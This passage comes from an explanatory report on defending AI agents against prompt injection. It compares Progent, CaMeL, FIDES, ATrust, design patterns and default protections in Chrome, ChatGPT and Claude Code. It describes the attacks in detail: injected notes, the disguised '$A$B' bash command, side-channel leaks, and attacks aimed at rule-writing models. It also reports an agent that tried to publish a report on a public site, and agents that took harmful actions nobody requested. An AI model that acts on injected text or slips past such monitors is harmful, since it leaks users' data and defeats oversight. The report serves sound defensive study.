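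The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels always covered the places where the attacker could write. A company would have to label its own data without knowing where attacks will come from. AgentDojo's code also counted three attacks on FIDES with checks as successful, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. These included messages that the policy allowed because they contained no links and revealed nothing confidential. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some harmless-looking messages still went out on the attacker's instructions.

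### Rules on each tool call in Progent

Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, such as one that allows email only to a certain address. It doesn't record where data came from. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. It then tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

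Nobody could write rules by hand for every possible request, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent works. Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. After the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

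One of the recent messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The injection might deceive the policy-writing model as well as the agent, and lead it to propose allowing the email. Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that settles certain logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver determines whether:

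```
A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)
```

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise the update adds a permission and needs approval. A person can decide, or a setting can accept all additions, reject them all or treat each tool differently. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates added a permission.

How well this would protect Bob's document depends on the first policy. If that policy only lets the assistant read the notes, permission to email the address in them is an addition, and a careful user might notice that the address is wrong. But if the policy already allows email to anyone, because Bob's address is still unknown, restricting email to the address in the notes counts as removing permissions. The change would then take effect automatically, even if the address were the attacker's. Progent has no record that the address came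 from a file outsiders can edit. An employer could close this gap with a permanent rule against outside recipients, which Progent applies before the rules for the task.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on utility. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They used GPT-4o to run the agent and to write the policies.

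They also approved every added permission automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect on the 1.0%, which depended on how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which GPT-4o wrote before seeing any untrusted text. With that policy and no updates, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first policy and every addition, no attacks succeeded.

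Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. For example, text on a seller's web page might cause a shopping agent to choose that seller's product from several that the user would accept. Progent also doesn't block false or harmful text in the agent's answer, because it checks only tool calls.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably secure with current language models. They ask instead which useful agents developers can secure today, and offer six patterns that each give up some flexibility. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Most of the examples below are theirs.

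| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A shop's chatbot sends a customer a link to their last order or to the password settings | Very little, since the model reads no outside data |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | An assistant reads today's calendar and emails the schedule to the user's boss | Change the text of the email by editing a calendar entry |
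| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | One model per file decides whether it is an invoice, and another emails the invoices to the accounts department | Get a malicious file treated as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted values by name, and a model without tools reads them | The model without tools finds an email address, and the planning model uses it without seeing it | Supply a false address |
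| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and other models | A program reads the calendar, has a model format it and emails the result | Change the text of the email |
| Context minimisation | The product removes text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it | A car dealer's chatbot turns a request for a quote into a database query, then deletes the request before it writes the answer | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

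CaMeL uses code-then-execute, which takes the dual-LLM pattern further by turning the plan into a formal program. Context minimisation deals with attacks by the user, such as the customer in the car example who tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The other patterns do little about an injection in the user's own message.

How well a pattern protects a product also depends on the tools the model can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that organises the files on a user's computer. If it had free access to the command line, it could run almost any command that a malicious file contained. Asking the user to confirm each command would be tedious, and few users could judge whether a command was safe.

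An assistant that uses plan-then-execute can still leak data, even if it commits to using only a command that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could have it use those commands to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Map-reduce works better for this job. The assistant can give each file to a separate model that must answer with one of a few fixed categories, and ordinary code can then move the file to the matching folder. At worst, a malicious file ends up in the wrong folder. But some jobs don't divide into independent questions about single files.

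Other jobs need a more flexible plan. If a user asks an email assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan has to allow for an unknown number of messages to people the assistant hasn't yet looked up. The maker could ask the user to check each message before it goes out, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could hide stolen data in invisible characters. Even a careful user would approve such a message.

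### Two tests for a design

Two simpler tests need only a description of what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining these capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- some way of sending data out.

Bob's assistant reads notes that others can edit, opens company documents and sends email. An agent with these three abilities can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it away.

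Willison points out that an agent's ability to send data out is easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image or show the user a link may be able to leak data even without an email tool. A single connection can also provide the whole combination. In his example, an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

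Users can create the same problem by connecting tools that are each safe alone. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes this easy, and no single vendor can prevent it. Willison therefore tells users to avoid the combination altogether. He is deeply suspicious of guardrails sold as a solution, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

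His test covers only the theft of data. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files fails in a different way, because an injection could destroy the user's work without sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this case as well. It says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
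- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the maker has to provide some other reliable check.

The maker of Bob's assistant could remove A by limiting it to notes that only trusted colleagues can edit. Removing B would make the assistant useless for this job, since it has to send a company document. The maker could also restrict C by letting the assistant email only trusted recipients unless the user has checked the message.

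Meta makes different choices for different products. A travel assistant needs access to the web and the user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books or pays for anything. A research assistant can visit any website and fill in forms, but it runs in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems reads only material from approved authors.

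An agent can sometimes switch combinations during a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files. An instruction from a web page could still influence it, but it couldn't send the files out.

The rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. An agent that satisfies it can still make mistakes, send spam or give the user false information from a malicious page. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and acknowledges that a design that satisfies it can still fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking.

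## Do the architectural defences hold up, and what do they cost?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent reportedly stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. In the few independent tests, limits on an agent's actions held up better than filters had, but nobody has attacked these limits as hard as researchers attacked the filters. The limits also made agents fail many legitimate tasks, especially ones where an agent has to work out the next step from what it has just read.

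### Why fixed attacks mislead here too

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo and similar benchmarks, which use fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that filters and trained models also looked strong on such lists until attackers could adapt to those defences. Attackers can adapt to architectural restrictions too, by looking for a harmful goal that the policy permits.

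Benchmarks hardly test this. Xiang and colleagues explain that most benchmark attacks aim at one preselected tool call, which often has little to do with the user's task. For example, an injection might tell an agent that is summarising a web page to post misinformation in a chat channel. A policy that allows only the tools needed for the summary easily blocks this. A real attacker could instead target a tool the task already needs, for example by raising a payment from $100 to $1,000, and a policy that restricts only tools would not block the change.

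Testers can also let the attacker choose the model's outputs directly, instead of searching for prompts that produce them. Any harm that follows is harm the policy permits, whichever model the product uses. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes attackers who have compromised the model, as well as adaptive ones. This test would be pointless for a defence trained into the model, because that defence stops working once the attacker controls the model.

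### LaunchSafe's test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a security vendor, ran one of the few independent tests of an architectural defence. They used Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes, to protect an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The same model wrote the rules, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The team paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo groups with every attacker goal in the same group, and ran the whole test three times.

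The fixed attack was a standard AgentDojo injection. The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules. It described the harmful action as a necessary step that somebody had already authorised, so that the model would add a permission for it.

| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
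| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| **Utility under attack** | | | |
| Banking | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Messaging | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Office | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate about sixfold, and the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its harmless-sounding disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues dismiss the difference of 1.8 percentage points as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3). Both rates come from only a few successes,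 so it remains unclear whether the adaptive attack is more effective in banking.

Progent's developers had attacked their own rule-writing model and reported that the attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, which is consistent with LaunchSafe's result. But LaunchSafe tried only one handwritten attack template. It didn't try an automated search, which had broken most of the filters, or an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the agent's randomness set to zero, so they can't show how Progent would do on other tasks. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and LaunchSafe builds its products on this type of defence.

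The agent also failed four in ten of the tasks it had previously completed under attack. This loss was clearest in the office tasks, where the small model had ignored every injection even without Progent, so adding Progent halved its utility without preventing any attacks. The protected agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because the model had to write the rules and then reconsider them after each tool call.

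Progent's developers had found little effect on utility with GPT-4o. A more capable model may well write rules that fit the task better, so LaunchSafe's figures probably overstate the loss for a strong model. Companies that run agents on cheap models could still see a similar loss.

### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

Easy tasks can also make a defence look better than it is. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan or policy. A defence that locks the plan at the start therefore loses few points on this benchmark, even if it would often fail in ordinary use.

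In one example, a user asks for a chart of last week's sales, and the agent has to fetch the figures from a billing service. The service replies that the address the agent used no longer exists. A useful agent would look up the new address and carry on, but one that must follow its original plan can only repeat the failed request. The plan could include a branch for this error, but nobody can list every possible error beforehand. Branches also let an attacker who controls the reply choose what the agent does next.

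*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 such tasks in programming, shopping and daily life. The agent must adapt its plan to what it finds, and the text it reads often contains helpful instructions as well as malicious ones. *AutoDojo* sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. In 18, the request specifies everything. In 30, the agent has to find some details of an action, such as a recipient, and in 12 it has to find out which action to take.

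According to *AutoDojo*, AgentDyn's developers found that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model they tried. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that is not evidence of security, because the agent never finished a task.

CaMeL may have failed because its plans are fixed. Another possible reason is that it needs detailed policies for each group of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* left it out of its own AgentDyn tests. If the testers who did run CaMeL lacked suitable policies, that may partly explain its score of zero. A company deploying CaMeL would have to write those policies itself.

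### ATrust and the cost of a fixed trust boundary

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) attributes lost utility to defences that fix at the start what to trust, often only the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table on a website using login details from a local file. A defence that trusts only the request can't verify the email address and password in the file, so it stops the agent from entering them.

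ATrust starts with the user's request as its trusted information and adds to it as the task proceeds. After each tool call, a small model trained for this purpose splits the result into segments and labels each one as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust condenses the related segments and adds them to the trusted information, which helps it assess the next result. It should discard an injection because the injection is unrelated to the task.

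Zhang and Lu compared ATrust with other defences on both benchmarks. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | AgentDojo: utility without attacks | AgentDyn: utility without attacks | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 33.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AuthGraph | 76.0% | 51.0% | 2.0% |
| PIGuard | 49.3% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| PromptArmor | 71.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
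| ATrust | 79.1% | 63.3% | 4.4% |

The filters PIGuard and PromptArmor lost almost as much utility as CaMeL on AgentDyn, so the problem isn't limited to architectural defences. A filter that removes instructions from documents can also remove the ones the agent needs. AuthGraph, which Zhang and Lu group with CaMeL as a system-level defence, kept nearly all of the undefended agent's utility and let through only 2.0% of attacks. This contradicts their claim that all existing defences lose a lot of utility on AgentDyn.

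CaMeL's result on AgentDojo was also far below the 77% that its developers reported. Their test used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and CaMeL may need a model that is good at writing plans. But the model's capability can't be the whole explanation, because CaMeL completed only 43.5% of the tasks with Kimi-K2.5, which completed 90.1% without a defence. Zhang and Lu were promoting a competing system and may have set up CaMeL less carefully than its developers did.

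ATrust itself works by recognition. Its small model reads whatever the attacker wrote, and no fixed rule limits what the agent can do afterwards. Zhang and Lu tested this weakness with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Attacks initially succeeded 3.6% of the time. Starting the injections with one handwritten sentence, which claimed that all the sources were trusted and useful, more than tripled the rate to 12.1%. PAIR, a program that automatically rewrites attacks, raised it from 3.6% to 8.3%. Both rates are still far below the 50.2% for an agent with no defence.

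Another of their experiments casts doubt on their explanation for the lost utility. They ran ATrust with its trust boundary fixed at the user's request, the practice they criticise in other systems. Attack success rose from 3.6% to 14.0%, but utility under attack fell only from 46.2% to 42.6%, so something other than a fixed boundary must explain most of CaMeL's failure on the same tasks.

ATrust used 9–16% more tokens than the undefended agent, whereas CaMeL used nearly three times as many, according to its developers.

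### Rules that match the wording of a command

Ordinary code can enforce a rule exactly and still miss an attack if the rule describes earlier attacks too literally. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model study successful attacks on an agent and write new defences against them. In one version, the model wrote patterns, and code blocked any tool call that matched one.

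After five rounds, this version had 97 rules. It was tested on attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The attacks' success rate fell from 36.6% to 23.2% for those the model had learned from, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% for new ones. The smaller drop is about two attacks in a test set of roughly 80.

In one attack, for example, the attacker had the agent store "ba" in a variable called A and "sh" in one called B, supposedly as a debugging exercise, and then told it to run `$A$B`. The computer expands this to `bash`, a program that can run any command. The version attacked had 18 rules, and none of them matched because the command never contained the word "bash". A database filter that searches for `1'='1` fails in the same way.

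In another version, the model wrote general security principles and added them to the agent's instructions. With these, the multi-message attacks succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The agent refused to run `$A$B` because the principles required it to consider what a disguised command would do and what the combined effect of a series of requests would be. Here, instructions that depended on the model's judgement worked much better than rules enforced by code.

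This result is weaker evidence against Progent or CaMeL than it may seem. The attackers were the agent's users, so these were jailbreaks rather than injections. The rules also listed what to block and allowed everything else, so they still relied on recognising attacks, even though ordinary code enforced them. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. If a task doesn't need the command line, Progent can refuse `$A$B` however the attacker spells it. But a programming agent usually needs the command line, so someone has to write rules that separate good commands from bad ones. The paper's text and main table both give the 26.5% and the 4.8%, but they differ on several other results.

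### What would get past a perfect monitor

Even if attackers never got around the rules, an agent could still do harm that the rules don't cover. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest unsolved problem to be tasks that require acting on untrusted text. For example, when an agent adds an emailed meeting request to the calendar, the sender has to influence the action. FIDES can reduce that influence to a yes or no, but other tasks need much more from the text.

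A developer might ask an agent to investigate a bug report that includes a command for reproducing the bug. Running the command would help with the task, but it could also steal the developer's passwords. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such steps, but an attacker could deceive the user into approving them, and the user may get so many requests that they stop reading them.

A monitor on tool calls also can't stop a false summary. If an attacker edited the meeting notes to say that Bob had approved the budget, the assistant would repeat this to the user, who might start spending the money. CaMeL's stated aims exclude such attacks. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not help either. Xiang and colleagues suspect that in many cases an agent that finds a malicious instruction in a document shouldn't keep using the rest of it.

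Private data can also leak through a *side channel*, where an outsider learns something from how a program behaves. For example, an agent's program might visit a public web page only if a private file shows that a merger is going ahead. The request contains nothing from the file, so a simple check of its data would find no problem, but the visit reveals the merger to the page's owner. CaMeL's developers demonstrated a leak through this kind of indirect dependency, and another in which the attacker triggers an error so that whether the program stops or continues reveals something private. One such leak may give only a yes or no, but 14 well-chosen answers are enough to identify any four-digit PIN, since 2^14 is more than 10,000. A monitor can track these indirect dependencies too, but doing so makes it larger and harder to check for mistakes.

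Information-flow control also fails if the labels are wrong. A user might paste web page text containing an attacker's instructions into a request, and the system would then treat those instructions as the user's. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one forgotten label could let an injection through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the labels, and the code that carries them, as part of the trusted core.

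Add-on monitors have particular difficulty labelling data by its source. Progent, for example, doesn't record where data came from. Narisetty and colleagues don't know whether any add-on monitor could trace data to its source without access to the model's internals. A maker can avoid the problem by building the agent so that untrusted values stay in labelled variables, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

Finally, someone has to write the policy. Xiang and colleagues criticise CaMeL's handwritten rule on payments in AgentDojo, which roughly requires the recipient to come from the user and to be allowed to see the payment details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the account number came from the email, not the user. But suppose the user asks the agent to repay Joe for a bouquet, and the agent looks up the price online. An attacker could inflate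 the price on the web page, and the payment would still go through, because the rule doesn't check where the amount came from.

A model can write rules that suit each request better, but Xiang and colleagues object that Progent lets its rule-writing model read unrestricted text from tools. LaunchSafe's adaptive attack through this route mostly failed, but a stronger one might succeed.

### Narrowing what the model has to judge

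Xiang and colleagues would leave some of these decisions to a model, but use the architecture to limit the information it gets and the decisions it makes. In the billing example, the agent would propose replacing the old address with the new one. A second model would then judge whether the change served the user's request, based on the proposed change and a structured record of the task, but not the web page that suggested it. A fixed rule would struggle with this because it can't tell a legitimate replacement from an unrelated and possibly dangerous source of data.

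Two of their other proposals rely more on ordinary code. In one, the model lists the instructions it intends to follow, and code searches the user's request and the outside documents to find where each came from. The product can then reject outside instructions, ask the user about them or have a model judge them.

In one architectural defence, a model writes a small program to check what a tool returns. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program might accept only a number from the correct cell of the revenue table and ignore the prose on the page. An attacker could still put a false number in the table, but an instruction hidden in a paragraph would have no effect.

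Training and architecture would then support each other, because the model would have to resist manipulation only on these narrow tasks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) also argues for combining them, using training to protect the agent's reasoning and restrictions to protect the boundary between the agent and its tools.

The benefit of combining a resistant model with a policy depends on whether the attacker knows the policy. Suppose the model follows 1% of injections and the policy blocks 90% of harmful actions. An attacker who picks a harmful action at random succeeds 0.1% of the time. An attacker who knows the policy will pick a harmful action it permits and succeed 1% of the time, so only the model's resistance provides protection. The policy still blocks the actions it forbids, even if the model follows every injection.

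Xiang and colleagues report no experiments, but ATrust provides some indirect support for their design. Its 4-billion-parameter model was trained only to judge which information a task needs. When Zhang and Lu gave the same job to a general-purpose model with 480 billion parameters, attack success rose from 3.6% to 35.1%. Training for a narrow task therefore mattered much more than size. But ATrust's model reads the attacker's text directly, which Xiang and colleagues want to avoid, so its results can't show how well their design would work.

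Hiding the text also leaves the attacker some influence, because the agent that proposes a change has read the attacker's page and might propose something harmful that looks reasonable. Xiang and colleagues identify this problem in DRIFT, an existing defence that removes suspicious text before a model judges changes to the plan.

They therefore don't guarantee security for general-purpose agents. They aim to stop simple attacks and make successful ones take a lot of effort, and they compare this with human assistants, who sometimes fall for phishing but wouldn't obey an order in a stranger's social media post. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues made the opposite choice in their six patterns, giving up flexibility for stronger protection. That choice is easier to justify for an agent that pays bills than for one that fixes bugs in an isolated copy of a project.

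## What do AI products now ship with by default?

Companies now build defences against prompt injection into ordinary AI products, but the default ones mostly rely on a model's judgement. ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leave their strictest restrictions off by default. Google Chrome is a partial exception, because it limits its browsing agent to certain websites from the start.

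### Chrome's browsing agent

Auto browse, a Chrome feature for users on paid plans, lets Google's Gemini model operate websites for them, for example to compare products or fill in a long form. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that in December 2026 Google extended it beyond its two most expensive AI plans, but only in the US and India. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes the feature as experimental and says users are responsible for what it does, including unexpected purchases.

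In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) gives the example of an agent that collects a recipe's ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. If a reader's comment under the recipe contained an injection telling the agent to open the user's webmail and copy the messages, an unrestricted agent could do it because the user is already logged in.

Before Chrome's agent opens a site not yet on the task's list, a *gating function* checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This function doesn't read web pages, so the comment can't influence it directly, and it should reject the webmail. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read, which would include the recipe site, and another of sites where it may also click and type, which would include the supermarket. Chrome's first version had only the second list, and Google hasn't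 said in its later descriptions whether it has since added the read-only list.

The model could also leak data by visiting a web address that contains it. Ordinary code prevents this by restricting the addresses the model generates to known, public ones.

Now suppose the comment tells the agent to add a bottle of wine to the cart. Both sites are already on the list, so limiting the agent to them doesn't help. Chrome relies instead on its User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that approves or rejects each action before the browser carries it out. The critic sees a description of the action but not the web page, much as Xiang and colleagues recommend, so an attacker has little chance to manipulate it. But this also means the critic can't check whether the recipe calls for wine.

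The user might still notice the wine before paying. Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", so that protection depends on the agent recognising when to pause. A classifier also checks every page for injections and blocks actions based on content it flags.

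All of these defences come with auto browse. Companies can pay for more in Chrome Enterprise Premium, which can stop an agent from sending sensitive data to public AI services and applies an employee's own access limits to the agent (Berschadski, 2026, *Future Mode Part 2*).

Google attacks auto browse with automated tools and checks its changes by measuring how often the attacks succeed, but it hasn't published those rates. It offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. It tells users that monitoring their tasks is "the most important way to protect against risk", which falls short of making the product safe for customers without expertise.

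### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, such as executives. OpenAI offered it to large organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company says it is "not necessary for most users".

Lockdown Mode closes the routes by which a hijacked model could send data out, rather than trying to detect injections. When it is on, ChatGPT reads only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends nothing outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode, file downloads and deep research, a feature for long investigations on the web. Of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, it removes external communication but leaves access to private data and exposure to untrusted content.

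Prompt injections can still reach the model. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and it doesn't automatically disable every connected app in company workspaces. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow there, and a careless choice could undo much of the protection. OpenAI advises them not to enable an action that changes something if an attacker might be able to see the result. For example, an agent that can edit a shared document could leak data to everyone who can open it.

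OpenAI publishes no figures for Lockdown Mode. An attack success rate would add little for a feature that ordinary code has switched off, but it would be useful for the connected apps that remain available.

Users who leave the setting off still have OpenAI's standard protections, which include sandboxing, monitoring and measures against leaks through web addresses. OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as network access in Codex. The label explains the danger but doesn't block anything. OpenAI says the industry hasn't fully dealt with some of these risks, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept them.

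### Claude Code's auto mode and sandbox

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It used to start in Manual mode, which asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions.

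According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, current versions of Claude Code do this on every plan when a developer works in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. There are exceptions for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and for developers who have chosen another default. Unattended scripts also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action in them that needs approval unless it was approved in advance.

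The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a separate model that looks for actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile text. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude can try a safer approach or ask the user. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. When auto mode's probes flag a possible prompt injection, Claude gets a warning before it reads the text.

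Some limits don't depend on the classifier. A user or company can write deny rules, which block particular tools or commands in every mode. A downloaded project's settings file also can't turn off the permission checks.

The new default, auto mode, is looser than Manual mode in one respect. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file-reading tools open anything outside the project folder, but Anthropic says that in auto mode it reads such files without asking. An attacker would still have to get the data past the classifier to steal it.

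The sandbox is a separate control that the user turns on. The classifier decides whether a command should run, while the sandbox limits which files and network addresses the command can reach while running. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a version that gives the program uploading code only a limited credential. A proxy attaches the credential that GitHub accepts only after checking, for example, that the upload is going to the permitted branch of the project, so an injected instruction to upload to a different branch would fail.

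Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. This may explain why the classifier became the default rather than the sandbox.

| Product | Protection | Availability | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Limits on sites | Included | Restricts the agent to sites that a gating function judges relevant |
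| Chrome auto browse | User Alignment Critic | Included | A model judges each action |
| Chrome auto browse | Injection classifier | Included | Recognises attacks |
| Chrome auto browse | Confirmations | Included | Uses a fixed list for sensitive sites and often a model's judgement elsewhere |
| Chrome for companies | Data-loss controls | Paid extra | Block transfers of sensitive data |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | Optional | Restricts connections to the outside |
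| Claude Code | Auto mode | Default for most sessions | A model judges actions |
| Claude Code | Deny rules | Optional | Restrict actions according to written rules |
| Claude Code | Sandbox | Optional | Restricts files and network access |

### Why people approve too readily

A permission prompt makes the user the reference monitor. The product shows the agent's proposed action and waits for the user to approve it. Nobody has to write a policy beforehand, and the user can catch the model's mistakes as well as attacks. At Anthropic, for example, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a user who read a permission prompt carefully could have stopped it too.

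Few people can keep reading approval prompts carefully. Developers using Claude Code get dozens or hundreds of them a day, often in the middle of other work. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything without looking will be right 999 times, and each uneventful approval makes the next prompt seem less worth reading.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts; its earlier figure was 93%. Most of the commands probably deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. By contrast, Anthropic notes, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the contrast is weak evidence about security.

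Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice permits almost any command. About 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Manual mode was the safer default in principle, but a large share of developers weren't getting its protection.

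An approval can also outlast the reason for it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and finds that many of the problems they address come from checking a permission once and trusting it indefinitely. A research design called PORTICO instead gives the agent permissions that expire as soon as it finishes the part of the task that needed them.

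A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts without requiring the user to trust the model more. A command that can change only the project's files and can't reach the network is much less risky to run without approval. Anthropic lists fewer prompts as one of the benefits of its sandbox. The reduction is smaller for tasks that constantly need outside services, because they keep running into the sandbox's limits.

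### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic tested whether auto mode catches more dangerous commands than people do. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

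The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Asking the testers as well would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16. Commands that look harmless to the classifier may therefore look harmless to people too, which would make prompting them a poor backup for the classifier.

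The study may exaggerate the difference. The testers weren't risking their own code or data, and developers would probably read a command more carefully if it could affect their company's live database. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the study, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also found harmful actions less often in auto mode than with manual approval when it examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also excludes sessions that weren't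 flagged.

Outside companies tested the classifier with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so it had not merely memorised the ones Anthropic saw. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

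Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode or prompts. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test provides very little evidence about what auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs also optimised its attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who practised against auto mode itself might do better.

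Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that developers at business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive developers may have adopted it first. It also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

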